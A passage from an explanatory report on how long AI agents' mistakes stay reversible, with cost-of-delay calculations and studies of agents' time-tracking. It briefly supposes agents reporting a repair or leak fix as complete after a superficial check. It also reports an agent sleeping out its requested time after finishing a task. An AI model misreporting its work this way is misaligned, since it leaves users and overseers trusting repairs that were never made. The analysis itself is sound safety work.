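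Another customer came close to a worse outcome in August, after someone accidentally deleted a database service. The customer created a new service and attached the old volume to it. This time the data were readable and the website came back, but the volume was still due for permanent removal on 12 August. The customer knew this and asked Railway to cancel the deletion (egartei5, in *cancel deletion of reattached Postgres volume*). An agent that tested its repair by loading the website would have found it working and might have reported a full recovery, days before the database disappeared again. A better test is to check that the volume is no longer scheduled for deletion.

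Because the link is emailed to the administrator, an agent may be unable to repair its own mistake. An agent with an API token but no access to that mailbox can delete a volume but has to find a person to restore it.

### When other people have changed the data since

A saved copy becomes harder to use as people keep working, often long before anyone purges it. In the PocketOS case, for example, any booking a rental firm entered on Saturday went into the old backup, so the database Railway recovered on Sunday could not have contained it.

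In Waghmare and Sufi's tests with text files, restoring a whole saved copy erased another writer's later work. A three-way merge kept that work and left edits to the same line for a person to resolve. Each result held in all four versions of the file, which had different characters and line endings.

The researchers also tried a more cautious rule, which restores the copy only if nobody has changed the file since the agent did. It never destroyed anyone's work, but it also failed to undo the agent's change when the edits were in separate paragraphs, where the merge succeeded. The four versions are variations on one test, so the results show what each method does in a given situation but not how often that situation arises.

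In Git, which most software teams use to keep a history of their code, a late attempt at recovery can undo the wrong person's work. A commit adds a set of changes to the history. A soft reset, a common way to undo the latest commit, moves the history back one step and leaves the files as they are. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, this restored the earlier state exactly if the agent's commit was an ordinary one and still the latest. If the commit had completed a merge of two lines of work, the reset restored the history and the files but not Git's record that a merge was in progress. If a colleague had committed something in the meantime, the reset removed the colleague's commit from the history and left the agent's mistaken one in place, though the colleague's file survived on disk. The researchers prevented this by adding a check that stopped the reset unless the latest commit was the agent's.

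Some ways of undoing an action were never available. In a test with SQLite, a small database program, the tool made each change final before it returned an answer to the agent, so the database's cancel command, `ROLLBACK`, had nothing to cancel. The researchers could restore the old value only because they had saved it beforehand. They wrote it back only if the row still contained the agent's value. This worked when nobody else had changed anything and when someone had changed a different row. If someone had changed the same row, the newer value stayed.

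In all these tests, the later change came before the recovery attempt began. Waghmare and Sufi did not test what happens when someone edits the data during recovery, which is likely in a busy system.

Storage services can reduce the damage from restoring old data by keeping the newer version too. If someone restores a deleted file in Google's Cloud Storage after a new file has taken its name, the restored file may replace the new one, but Google keeps the new one as an archived or soft-deleted copy. Railway restores a backup to a new volume and leaves the previous volume in the project. People can then undo a hasty restoration, although someone still has to combine the two versions.

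Later work can make a deletion unsafe to undo, and this happens sooner when the data are used heavily. A report that ten people are editing may be safe to restore automatically for only a few minutes, even if the service keeps deleted copies for 30 days. For an archive that nobody opens, the limit is the full 30 days. An agent that relies only on the retention period will overestimate how long it has to restore the files that people use most.

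### Taking back a message

A sender can't normally delete an email from another organisation's mail server, so undo features for email mostly work by delaying the message before it goes out. When Google made "undo send" a standard feature of Gmail in 2015, users could choose a delay of 5 to 30 seconds. The delay applies only in Gmail's own apps, so an agent that sends mail through Gmail's API has no time to cancel a message.

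An organisation can do more to undo a message sent between its own staff, because it controls both mailboxes. In 2023 Microsoft moved message recall for its business mail onto its own servers, where it can remove a message even after a colleague has opened it. It can't remove a message sent to a customer at another company.

Chat services can offer more time because they run the apps at both ends of a conversation. In 2022, Apple introduced a two-minute limit for unsending an iMessage, and WhatsApp extended its limit to a little over two days. Both show the recipient that the sender removed a message. Apple warns that recipients with older software may still see the original.

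These limits matter only if they last until the sender notices the mistake and end before the recipient reads the message. Senders can seldom see when a message is read, but reply times give a rough idea, since people who reply have usually read the message. In *Evolution of Conversations in the Age of Email Overload*, Kooti and colleagues (2015) studied more than two million users of Yahoo's mail service. The most common reply time was two minutes, and about half of all replies came within an hour. These figures leave out unanswered messages, which may have been read within seconds or only after days. The figures are also more than ten years old, and people now read more of their mail on phones.

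Gmail's 30-second limit for cancelling a message will usually pass before anyone has read it. An agent that checks a message a minute after sending it is therefore too late to cancel, even though the recipient may not have seen it yet. WhatsApp allows two days to delete a message, but most people will probably have read it well before then. The agent can still delete the message at that point, but this no longer prevents them from learning what it said.

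### After someone has read it

People who have read a message may still remember it after the sender deletes it. Waghmare and Sufi make this point about public posts.

If a message was wrong, correcting it helps more than deleting it. Suppose an agent tells 40 customers that a shop will be closed on Monday, when it will be open. Deleting the message on Sunday wouldn't inform the customers who had already read it of the mistake, but a second message would. Deletion could also do harm, because customers who receive the correction may want to see the original. The correction has a time limit too, since it needs to reach each customer before they make other plans.

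A correction doesn't help if the message was true but confidential. Suppose the agent posts an employee's salary in a channel with 20 members, and three of them see it before someone notices the mistake. Deleting the post keeps the figure from the other 17, although the first three still know it. Deletion protects less with each new reader, so it is worth doing quickly even after the first person has read the post.

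A leaked password is easier to deal with than a leaked salary because its owner can make it worthless. If an agent sends a database password to the wrong person, the agent's principal should replace the password rather than spend time trying to recall the message. Replacement works even if the recipient has read the message or a copy remains. There is no deadline for replacing the password, but the recipient can use it until then.

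An attack on Railway in October 2026 shows this on a large scale, although people, not a customer's agent, were at fault. Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues (2026) write in *Incident Report* that the intruder obtained and decrypted stored settings, which often include passwords and access keys, from at most 1.85 per cent of customers' workspaces, or about 100,000. Railway's engineers became aware of the intruder at 13:58 UTC on 20 October, six and a half hours after the first break-in at 07:28. Nobody could take the secrets back, so Railway cancelled the access tokens it had issued before the incident and asked AI companies to cancel their customers' keys. Datta (2026) writes in *Railway's security incident* that some developers had by then reported charges for AI services they had not used.

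Datta, who writes for the database company Prisma, warns that creating a new password does not disable the old one. On Prisma's service both work until the customer removes the old one, and running `connection rotate` is not enough by itself. An agent that creates a new password, sees the application connect and reports the leak as fixed would leave anyone who has the leaked password with full access. The safe order is to create the new password, move every application to it, delete the old one and then confirm that the old one no longer works. The database's access records between the leak and the deletion may show whether anyone used the leaked password, and what they could have read or changed.

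## How to calculate the cost of delay

A leaked password can do harm every hour until its owner replaces it, while a deleted file can sit in the trash for a month without harm before it becomes impossible to restore. A single function can describe both cases, and also shows how much it would be worth to notice a mistake sooner.

The recovery cost L(d) is the lowest expected total loss when recovery starts d hours after the action. The total includes the harm done while waiting, the cost of the repair and the residue. Because a repair may fail, the expected loss is an average over the possible outcomes, weighted by probability. L(d) uses the lowest expected loss because it assumes that whoever is in charge chooses the best plan still available at that hour.

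Suppose a leaked password costs its owner $50 an hour and takes four hours to replace. Then L(d) = 50 × (d + 4), which rises by $50 with every hour of delay. For the file in the trash, L(d) is a few minutes of someone's time until day 30, when it jumps to the value of the file.

### Why an earlier start should not cost more

If waiting is always allowed, L(d) cannot fall as d grows. Suppose Anna can start repairing a mistake two hours after the action, while Ben can start only after ten. Anna could wait eight hours and then follow Ben's best plan. She would suffer the same harm and pay for the same repair, so her total loss would be L(10). Her own best plan has a loss of L(2), and waiting is one of her options, so L(2) can't be more than L(10). The same argument works for any two starting times.

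The argument shows only that being able to start a repair early does no harm. Repairing at once may still be a bad idea. Suppose an agent changes a setting by mistake, and changing it back would crash a job that will run for another hour. Changing it back now costs $300 because of the crash, while changing it back in an hour costs $20. L(0) and L(1) are then both $20, because someone who learns of the mistake immediately can let the job finish before changing the setting back.

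An agent that repairs things hastily loses this advantage. In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a repair step called a refresh, in which the agent looks at its surroundings again. Their agent, the language model Qwen3-14B, did household tasks in a text-based simulation. They ran each task from the same point with and without a refresh. In some runs, they first showed the agent a view from two actions earlier. The main comparison covered 93 tasks that the agent could finish if left alone.

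When the agent's view was correct, an immediate refresh made it fail six of the 93 tasks. When its view was outdated, an immediate refresh led to a net gain of seven completed tasks, and a refresh one action later led to a net gain of eleven (it made 15 succeed and four fail). The difference between seven and eleven is well within the margin of error. A refresh helped more when the view was outdated than when it was correct, but the gap showed no steady trend as the delay grew. It was 14 percentage points for an immediate refresh, 18 after one action, 15 after two and 14 after four. There is better evidence that needless refreshes do harm, although a second set of 100 tasks, including some the agent failed anyway, showed no harm on average.

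Xiao and colleagues then trained a small program to decide whether and when to refresh. The earliest it could do so was one action after the error. Over 300 test runs, it raised the success rate from 70.3 to 73.3 per cent, and it never intervened in the 75 runs where nothing was wrong. The program did better by using the option to wait, which the argument about Anna assumes.

An agent whose session ends on Friday evening can't wait until Monday to make a repair. Some deadlines also start when someone notices the mistake, such as the 24 hours for reversing an ACH transfer. If the only colleague who can confirm that a payment was a duplicate is away until Monday, a company that notices the payment on Friday has to decide without her. Recovery can cost less if the company notices it on Monday, because it can ask her first.

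Acting early can also get in the way of a better remedy that appears later. For example, the rental firms that used PocketOS were already working from the old backup when Railway recovered the newer data. The argument would still hold if PocketOS had been free to wait, because waiting for a better remedy would have been one of its options. But the rental firms needed a working system that weekend.

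An agent should therefore try to find its mistakes as early as possible, and treat the timing of the repair as a separate decision.

### Definitions that leave out a late start

Earlier definitions of reversibility come from reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding it for good results. *There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn et al., 2021) defines an action's reversibility as the highest probability, over all the ways the program could behave, of returning to the earlier state within K steps. The count begins straight after the action, so an order that can be cancelled for the next five minutes and one that can be cancelled for the next month both score 1, as long as cancelling takes no more than K steps.

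Grinsztajn and colleagues estimate reversibility by training a model to put pairs of events in chronological order. If two events always occur in the same order, something irreversible probably happened between them. *Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises the method's fixed time window because it misses long paths back to an earlier state. It replaces the window with a running estimate of how likely the agent is to return within K steps, for any chosen K. A larger K includes longer return paths, but the measure still does not give the latest time at which the agent can start to return.

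*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives less weight to states that take the program longer to reach. A state N steps away counts as γ^N, with γ slightly below 1. If γ = 0.99, a state ten steps away counts as 0.90 and one a hundred steps away as 0.37. The method penalizes the program for actions that make states harder to reach.

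One part of Krakovna and colleagues' method comes close to accounting for a late start. Some harm is delayed, as when a program puts a vase on a conveyor belt and the vase breaks when it reaches the end. To catch this, they imagine that the program does nothing for k steps after the action, then check which states it can still reach. They average the results over all values of k, with weights of (1 − γ)γ^k.

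Suppose the program can save the vase only during the first W of these idle steps. If the penalty ignores distance and counts only whether the program can save the vase, the weights add up to a penalty of γ^W. With γ = 0.99, the penalty is 0.97 for a window of three steps and 0.79 for one of 24. If someone has a 1 − γ chance of noticing a mistake at each step, the weights equal the chance that they notice it after exactly k steps, and the penalty is the probability that they notice too late to save the vase.

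Krakovna and colleagues chose the weights that discount the future, and their penalty does not set a deadline. A measure based only on whether a state is reachable also gives the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred, so they prefer to average reachability over many states. They acknowledge that their measure includes the time needed to reach a state but not other costs.

In *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) count those costs. They call an action "k-bounded" reversible if undoing it costs at most k, either with good luck or in the worst case. In their example, a shopping agent can cancel an order for 1 unit before the item ships and return it for 10 units afterwards. To get the item back into the cart, the agent must also search for it and try again to add it, which brings the totals to 3 and 12. The item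 may sell out before each attempt, so in the worst case there is no limit on the cost.

The model does not include time, but it is easy to add. If s(d) is the chance that the order has shipped by hour d, the average cost of undoing the purchase at that hour is L(d) = 1 + 9 × s(d). If half of all orders ship within six hours, L(6) is 5.5 units. This assumes that the shop always accepts returns. A return deadline would add another jump in the cost.

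*Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr et al., 2021) reviews measures of how dangerous a traffic situation is, including two that measure how late a car can start to respond. The "time to maneuver" is how long the car can wait before a given manoeuvre, such as braking, can no longer prevent a collision. The "time to react" is the longest of these times over all the manoeuvres considered. An agent with several ways to recover from a mistake could calculate how long it can wait in the same way.

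### The chance of missing a window

Let W be the length of the recovery window, r the time needed to repair a mistake and m the average time needed to detect one, all in hours. Recovery succeeds if someone notices the mistake within W − r hours, which leaves enough time for the repair.

The simplest assumption about detection is that someone is equally likely to notice the mistake in any given hour, however long it has gone unnoticed. The detection delay then follows an exponential distribution, and the chance that nobody has noticed after t hours is exp(−t/m), which means e (about 2.718) to the power of −t/m. The chance of missing the window is therefore:

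exp(−(W − r)/m) if W is greater than r, and 1 otherwise.

Suppose the company's agent pays 2 per cent of its invoices by mistake, and each invoice is for $8,000. The average detection delay is 12 hours, the handling time is four hours, and the company loses the full amount of any payment it doesn't recover in time. These figures are invented. If the company never recovered anything, it would lose an average of 0.02 × $8,000 = $160 per payment.

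The repair takes four hours, so with a 24-hour window someone has to notice the mistake within 20 hours. The chance that nobody does is exp(−20/12), or 18.9 per cent, and the expected loss is about $30 per payment. With a three-hour window, the repair cannot finish in time, so the expected loss is the full $160.

| Window | Chance of missing it | Expected loss per payment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 100% | $160 |
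| 6 hours | 85% | $135 |
| 12 hours | 51% | $82 |
| 24 hours | 19% | $30 |
| 48 hours | 2.6% | $4 |
| 72 hours | 0.3% | $0.55 |

If the company halved the average detection delay to six hours, the expected loss with a 24-hour window would drop from $30 to about $6. Halving the handling time would reduce it only to $26. With the three-hour window, faster detection alone would not reduce the loss, because the repair would take too long even if the agent noticed every mistake immediately. Cutting the handling time to one hour would lower the loss to $135, and cutting the average detection delay to one hour as well would lower it to $22.

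Adding an hour of handling time raises the chance of missing the window as much as shortening the window by an hour, because only the difference between the two matters. If detection takes 12 hours on average, either change raises that chance by about 9 per cent of its previous value, as long as the window is longer than the handling time.

The formula also assumes that someone will eventually notice every mistake. If one mistake in ten is never noticed, the expected loss with the 24-hour window rises from $30 to $43, and no window, however long, could bring the loss below $16.

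### Several deadlines in a row

Missing a recovery window usually means using a more expensive remedy. The expected cost is the cost of the cheapest remedy plus, for each deadline, the extra cost of missing it multiplied by the chance of missing it.

Suppose the company can cancel a payment for free during the first three hours, and cancelling takes one hour. Until hour 24 it can recall the money through its bank, which takes four hours and costs $200 in fees and staff time. After that it has to negotiate with the supplier and loses $2,000 on average.

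The chance of noticing too late to cancel is exp(−2/12), or 85 per cent, and missing that deadline adds $200. The chance of noticing too late for the recall is 19 per cent, and missing that deadline adds another $1,800. A mistake therefore costs an average of 0.85 × $200 + 0.19 × $1,800, or about $509. At a 2 per cent error rate, this comes to about $10 per payment. Two-thirds of this cost comes from missing the recall deadline, although the company misses it much less often than the cancellation deadline.

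The calculation so far assumes that a recall always works. If the bank recovers the money only 60 per cent of the time, and the company can still negotiate after a failed recall, the average cost of that stage rises from $200 to $1,000, which doubles the expected loss per payment to about $21. A remedy's deadline may therefore matter less than how often the remedy works.

The formula works only if the remedies are in order, with cheaper ones expiring first. If a more expensive remedy expires before a cheaper one, the company would never choose it and can leave it out. Each deadline also has to allow for handling time. If a window closes at hour 30 but the work takes 20 hours, the company has to start by hour 10, which is before the hour-20 deadline for starting the four hours of work in the 24-hour window.

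Some harm builds up steadily and has no deadline. The leaked password that costs $50 an hour causes an average loss of 50 × (m + r), or $800 with the same detection delay and handling time. The company doesn't need to know how the delays vary, only their average.

Fraud gives a rough idea of how much such losses can grow. *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends*, the accounting firm Porte Brown's summary of a 2026 survey, gives a median loss of $40,000 for frauds caught within six months and $1.12 million for those that lasted more than five years. Delay may not explain the whole difference. Managers, for example, steal more than ordinary employees and may be better at hiding it. Fraud losses also grow because the thief keeps stealing, so they are closer to the losses from an agent that repeats the same mistake every week than to a single duplicate payment, which stays at $8,000.

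### When detection delays are not exponential

The exponential assumption makes the arithmetic easy, but people don't look for mistakes at a constant rate. Suppose the company's bookkeeper checks the ledger every morning at nine, weekends included, and finds every mistake made since the last check. If the agent pays invoices at all hours, the average detection delay is still 12 hours. But the delay never exceeds 24 hours, and every delay up to that limit is equally likely.

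*A note on "The Need for End-to-End Evaluation of Cloud Availability"*, a 2014 paper on cloud outages, gives the formula for regular checks. If someone checks a service every T hours, the chance of missing an outage that lasts L hours, where L is less than T, is 1 − L/T. For the company, L is the 20 hours in which someone must notice the mistake and T is 24 hours, so the chance of a miss is 1 − 20/24, or 17 per cent. The expected loss is $27 per payment, close to the $30 from the exponential formula.

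The average combines payments with very different risks. The company misses the window for every mistaken payment made between 9 a.m. and 1 p.m., and for none made at other times. If the agent pays at 10 a.m., the bookkeeper notices 23 hours later, with one hour left for a four-hour repair. If it pays at 2 p.m., she notices after 19 hours and has five hours left. The exponential formula gives both payments the same 19 per cent chance of a miss. With a window of 28 hours, the daily check would catch every mistake in time, but the exponential formula would still predict a loss of $22 per payment.

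A check at the end of each month works the same way, but the delays can be longer. If the agent makes a mistaken payment on the 2nd, the bookkeeper finds it about four weeks later, but if it makes one on the last morning of the month, she finds it that afternoon. A 24-hour window for undoing a payment would usually close before she looked. A 32-day window would be long enough for any mistake.

People may also take longer to notice problems outside office hours. *Characterizing User and Provider Reported Cloud Failures* (2021) found that users reported no failures of the cloud services AWS and Azure at weekends. The services may have failed less often then, or people may not have been at work to notice. The second possibility is worrying for an agent that works through the weekend, because its mistakes would continue while nobody was looking.

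People also leave some things for a very long time. Barabási's *The origin of bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics* shows that one user's very long delays in replying to emails were much more common than an exponential distribution would predict. Malmgren and colleagues' *A Poissonian explanation for heavy tails in e-mail communication* (2009) reports a similar pattern in the gaps between the emails a person sends, and attributes it to daily and weekly routines. Neither study is about mistakes, but replies to a supplier's email about a duplicate payment may have similar delays.

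When some mistakes take much longer to notice than others, short windows can be safer than the exponential formula suggests, and long windows more dangerous. Suppose someone notices 80 per cent of mistakes after an average of two hours, perhaps because the agent checks its own work, and the other 20 per cent after an average of 52 hours. The overall average is still 12 hours. With a 24-hour window, the expected loss is $22 per payment, compared with $30 under the exponential formula. With a 72-hour window, it is almost $9, compared with $0.55.

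Under the exponential assumption, if nobody has noticed a mistake after ten hours, the expected wait is another 12 hours. In the mixed case, a mistake that has gone unnoticed that long is almost certainly one of the slow ones, so the expected wait is about another 50 hours.

Most measurements of how long agents' mistakes go unnoticed come from software. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) followed 4,505 changes that coding agents had made to popular open-source projects. Within 30 days, 4.5 per cent needed a fix, as judged by human reviewers and a language model. Over a shorter period that allowed a comparison, the rate was 3.7 per cent for agents and 2.3 per cent for people. The invented error rate of 2 per cent is therefore of a realistic size, at least for code.

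The invented delay of 12 hours looks optimistic by comparison. Half of the fixes that arrived within 30 days came in the first week. An exponential distribution with an average delay of about 11 days would match that figure. If the company took that long on average to notice a mistaken payment, a 24-hour window would reduce its expected loss only from $160 to $148. The 11 days include the time to write and approve the fix, so detection alone was faster. The estimate also leaves out mistakes that nobody fixed within 30 days.

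Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked individual lines of code for longer. Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0 per cent of the lines written by agents and 2.7 per cent of those written by people, and corrections came fastest in the first few weeks. This doesn't rule out an exponential distribution, because even if each mistake has a constant chance of being discovered, discoveries come fastest at the start, when the most mistakes remain.

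A company that keeps records of its own mistakes doesn't need the exponential formula. It can estimate the chance of a miss as the share of recorded mistakes that people noticed more than W − r hours after the action. It should calculate this share separately for different times of day and for payments made just before or just after a regular check. The estimate will still be too low, because the records leave out mistakes that nobody has found.

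## Whether current agents track elapsed time

To work out how much time is left to undo a mistake, an agent needs to know how long ago it acted. A language model can't measure that by itself.

### Where an agent gets the time

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *ChronoState* (Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a token's position in this sequence does not measure elapsed time. The model also does nothing between calls. Suppose the company's agent pays the duplicate invoice on Friday afternoon, and the bookkeeper asks it on Monday whether the invoice needs any more work. If the text contains no dates, the model receives the same input as if the bookkeeper had asked a minute after the payment.

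The system around the model can help an agent track elapsed time by adding a timestamp to every message. Otherwise, the agent can call a clock tool or infer the time from the transcript, such as from a file's date or a log line that gives the length of a test. According to *Before You Continue* (2026), a study of conversational assistants, widely used chat products don't seem to timestamp each message, and at most give the model the current date or time. An agent with only that information may be unable to tell how long ago it made a payment.

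Siavoshian and colleagues trained small add-ons to a language model to make choices that depend on elapsed time, such as whether to refresh stored data or whether a job can still meet its deadline. A version that read the elapsed time in its prompt chose correctly in 98.9 per cent of cases. Another version, which received the time as a number fed directly into the network, reached 93.1 per cent. Its score fell to 55.1 per cent without the number and to 33.2 per cent with the number from a different case, so a wrong time was worse than none. An agent could make the same kind of error about an undo window of a few hours if it read a clock set to another time zone.

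### Judging when information is out of date

*Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents recheck information once it is old. Its dataset, TicToc, covers 76 scenarios, from airline baggage rules, which rarely change, to stock prices, which change within seconds. Each conversation ends with a question that the agent could answer from an earlier tool result or by calling the tool again. In some conversations, the user has made a booking and later asks whether it still stands.

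The researchers made three versions of each of 1,864 conversations, which differed only in the time before the last question. The gap was about three seconds, three minutes or three hours in fast-changing scenarios, and about three minutes, three days or three months in slow ones. For each version, at least five people judged whether the agent should call the tool again, and the researchers kept the 3,016 versions on which people clearly agreed. An agent's score is the average of how often it called the tool when people wanted it to and how often it refrained when they didn't. An agent that always called the tool would score 50 per cent, as would one that guessed.

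The best of 18 models scored just above 55 per cent without timestamps, and none scored above 65 per cent with a timestamp on every message. Most models called tools more often when they had timestamps, even when people thought a new call was unnecessary. Stating the elapsed time in the message ("2 minutes passed") made no difference to most models and added at most four points for the rest, so difficulty subtracting one time from another doesn't explain the low scores.

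The models also called tools more often in longer conversations, even when Cheng and colleagues compared conversations with similar time gaps, of about three minutes or about three days. They suggest that models use the number of turns to judge how old information is. An agent that judged a payment's age this way would treat a payment made before an idle weekend as recent on Monday, and one made ten minutes ago as old if it had taken many turns since.

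A general reminder to be aware of elapsed time had almost no effect. A longer prompt with examples of when to recheck substantially improved the performance of OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, but helped most other models little. Fewer than one in six of the reasoning texts that Qwen3 models wrote before answering contained any word about time.

Training worked better. Cheng and colleagues used direct preference optimisation, which shows a model two possible responses and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. They required a larger gap between the two when people favoured one more strongly, adding a margin of |S − 1.5|, where S is the average judgement on a scale from 0 for a direct answer to 3 for a tool call. They trained five open models with at most 8 billion parameters on 50 of the scenarios and tested them on the other 26. All five improved greatly, which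 makes it plausible that agents could also learn about recovery windows from examples.

TicToc does not measure that ability. Its agents can always refresh old information with one more call, but calling the bank again after its deadline doesn't make the payment reversible. Rechecking is still useful before a repair, since the supplier may already have returned the money. The models tested are also old by now, so the 65 per cent ceiling is weak evidence about the agents of late 2026.

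### Acting before a deadline

A negotiation with a deadline is more like a recovery window, because an acceptable offer can no longer be accepted once time runs out. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had two copies of GPT-5.1-chat-latest, a model that then powered ChatGPT, negotiate a job contract. As hiring manager and candidate, they had 240, 300 or 360 seconds to agree on terms such as salary and start date. Each message used up time at 150 words per minute. The agents knew this rule but had no clock.

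The agents closed 12 of 300 deals when they were told only the total time at the start, and 97 of 300 when they also saw the remaining time at every turn. Their offers were about as generous in both cases, but the odds that the other side accepted an offer were six times as high when the agents saw the remaining time. When the limit was five to nine turns instead of a number of seconds, they closed 98 to 100 per cent of deals.

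Messages in the time-limited negotiations averaged 93 words, which took about 37 seconds. At that pace, 240 seconds allow about six messages, and the same model almost always reached a deal in six turns. It could bargain quickly enough, but it either did not convert its word count into seconds or did not act on the result. Sehgal and colleagues caution that the comparison is inexact because message length does not count against a turn limit.

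Even with the countdown, two-thirds of the negotiations ended without a deal. The agents closed more deals when each turn instead included a warning, without a number, that the deadline was approaching and they should act with urgency. Part of their difficulty was therefore in responding to time pressure. A similar warning might get an agent to cancel a payment in time, but it could also make the agent repair things too soon, as with the setting that was better to change back an hour later.

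The countdown produced a statistically significant improvement in five of ten model configurations. It raised GPT-4.1's deal-closing rate from 45 to 72 per cent but made almost no difference to the small open model Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched off, which stayed near 32 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 closed hardly any deals in either condition, so its results could reflect poor timekeeping, poor bargaining or both.

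In May 2026 the researchers tried two simpler aids on three of the models. Repeating the total time at every turn raised GPT-4.1 from 40 to 47 per cent and GPT-5.1 from 2 to 7 per cent, well short of what the countdown achieved. It did not help GPT-5-mini. They also told agents to estimate the elapsed and remaining time before each move, with these results:

| Model | Deals closed with the total time given once | With an instruction to track time | With the remaining time shown each turn |
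|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 43% | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 2% | 36% | 24% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16% | 14% | 35% |

GPT-5.1 did better when told to track the time than when shown it, but the same instruction could seriously harm GPT-5-mini's performance. In a version of the test where words took up no time, GPT-5-mini closed 98 per cent of deals in 240 seconds without the instruction and 21 per cent with it. A company that adds such an instruction to its agent's prompt should therefore test it on the model it uses.

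An agent often learns of a recovery window from a single statement early in its work, such as a line in a tool's reply. The negotiators in this study learned of their deadline in the same way, and the results suggest that this may not be enough. But they could not check a clock and, unlike an agent undoing an action, did not have to notice a mistake or choose a remedy.

Gaia2, a benchmark from Meta, comes closer to ordinary office work. Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) built a simulated phone with 12 apps, including messages, a calendar and a cab service. The simulation's clock keeps running while the model generates its response, so a slow agent can miss an event while reasoning. In one task, the agent has to ask colleagues who will order a cab, and order one itself if nobody answers within three minutes. An automatic checker tests whether each timed action happens close enough to the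 right moment. *ARE* (2025), an earlier paper on the same platform, explains that agents have to start such actions themselves, not just set an alert.

GPT-5 with high reasoning effort had the best overall score, 42 per cent, but failed on the time-sensitive tasks. According to slides for a conference talk on *Gaia2*, "thinking models perform well when there is no time deadline". The cab task has the same structure as asking a supplier about a suspected duplicate payment and recalling it if no answer comes by three o'clock. Gaia2 does not test whether an agent can choose the right time limit, because the user states how long to wait.

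Agents newer than GPT-5, which dates from 2025, still miss some timed steps. *Words to World* (2026) reports on 15 simulated smart-home tasks with timing requirements. Claude Opus 5, running in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, met all the timing requirements in 10 tasks. OpenAI's Astra and Sol, running in its tool Codex, each did so in eight. The difference between the models means little with so few tasks. Another agent, Hermes, sometimes failed to set up the later action that a task required. An agent that intends to check on a refund on Thursday can fail in the same way if it doesn't schedule the check.

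### Estimating how long things take

To decide whether it can still use a remedy, an agent has to estimate how long ago it acted and how long the repair will take. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) measured both skills in recent agents, along with the ability to work for a set time, using 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks. The tasks included programming, web research and document editing.

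In the largest experiment, each task came with an instruction to work on it for a full period, such as 5 minutes. Each agent did each task three times with different periods, each typically four times as long as the next shorter one. The periods ranged from one minute to 60 hours. The agents could check the time with their tools, but a separate timer that they could not access measured the runs. A typical deviation of 2 means that runs usually lasted about twice or half as long as requested. This figure is a geometric mean, so it counts a run that is twice as long as requested the same as one that is half as long.

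| Model | Runs within 5 per cent of the requested time | Typical deviation | Increase in runtime when asked for 16 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 1.18 times | 12.1 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 1.77 times | 5.0 times |
| Fable 5.1 | 4% | 2.86 times | 1.9 times |

Fable 5.1, a model from Anthropic, mostly worked for as long as the task needed. It ran over on 79 per cent of the shortest requests and stopped early on 89 per cent of the longest. Fable ran in Claude Code and the OpenAI models ran in Codex. The software explained little of the gap between them, since the gap persisted when Fable ran in Codex and Astra ran in Claude Code.

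One of Fable's runs shows how an agent could lose a short recovery window. Fable was asked to take 75 seconds. It could have checked the clock at the start with one call, but it reasoned for ten minutes before doing so. It then started counting from that reading and answered after 15 minutes. An agent that reasoned this long about whether a payment was a duplicate might find that the bank had already sent the money.

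Astra kept time better, but in 14 of the 158 runs that the researchers could classify, it appeared to finish the task and then slept until the time was up. Sleeping wastes the time of a user who asked for an hour of effort, though it would be useful for an agent that has to wait for a job to end before repairing something.

The researchers also asked each agent how long it had taken over 23 tasks that it had finished without a set time. With the transcript intact, the answers were close, and Sol was typically off by a factor of 1.07. With timestamps and other clues removed, Sol's typical error rose to a factor of 5.38, and Fable's and Astra's rose to about 2.6. Short quiz questions caused most of the error for Sol and Astra. Excluding those questions, the three models' errors were between 1.4 and 2.0.

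The agents therefore estimated elapsed time largely from clues in their transcripts. Software that condenses an old transcript to save space could delete those clues, and an agent might then estimate that it made a payment two hours ago when it actually made it five hours ago. Keeping the time of every action that changes something would prevent this. The result also means that Fable's deviation of 2.86 times is weak evidence that it cannot track time, because Fable could say fairly accurately how long it had worked but did not adjust its work to the request.

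The agents' predictions were worse. Their forecasts of their own runtime before a task were typically wrong by a factor of 2.6 to 3.8, and most were too long. Sol's averaged about three times the actual runtime. With the same error, Sol would expect a 20-minute repair to take an hour. If 45 minutes were left in the window, it would wrongly conclude that it was too late and perhaps turn to a more expensive remedy. If several hours were left, the error would be harmless because it would only make Sol start early. AgentTime did not test repairs with a closing window, so it is unknown whether forecasts for repairs would be as far off.

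### Knowing the time without using it

*Before You Continue* tested something closer to a recovery window, because some of its conversations set deadlines, such as a rule to act within 30 minutes. Others set a minimum wait or a period with a start and an end. The user later asks a question that involves breaking the rule but doesn't mention it. In one example, an assistant had told a patient to stop drinking two hours before arriving for a tooth extraction under sedation. When the patient asked, 35 minutes after that cutoff, whether to gulp or sip a bottle of water, the model Kimi K3 recommended steady sips.

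Thirteen models answered correctly 92.4 per cent of the time when researchers asked them directly how much time had passed, but they caught only 30.5 per cent of the broken rules. Claude Opus 5 caught the most, at 84.9 per cent, compared with 47.8 per cent for the next best model. It also gave the most false alarms, in 7 per cent of the cases where the user was within the rule, compared with an average of 2 per cent.

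Models caught 36.1 per cent of violations when every message had a timestamp. In matched conversations that gave only the time of the earlier event and the current time, they caught 18.6 per cent, although those two times are enough to calculate the gap. When the conversation contained no times, the models asked for the missing information in 3.7 per cent of cases. They also did worse when the user reported an action as done (28.2 per cent) than when the user was in the middle of it (44.0 per cent). This suggests that they may do poorly at recovery, which always starts from an action that someone has already taken.

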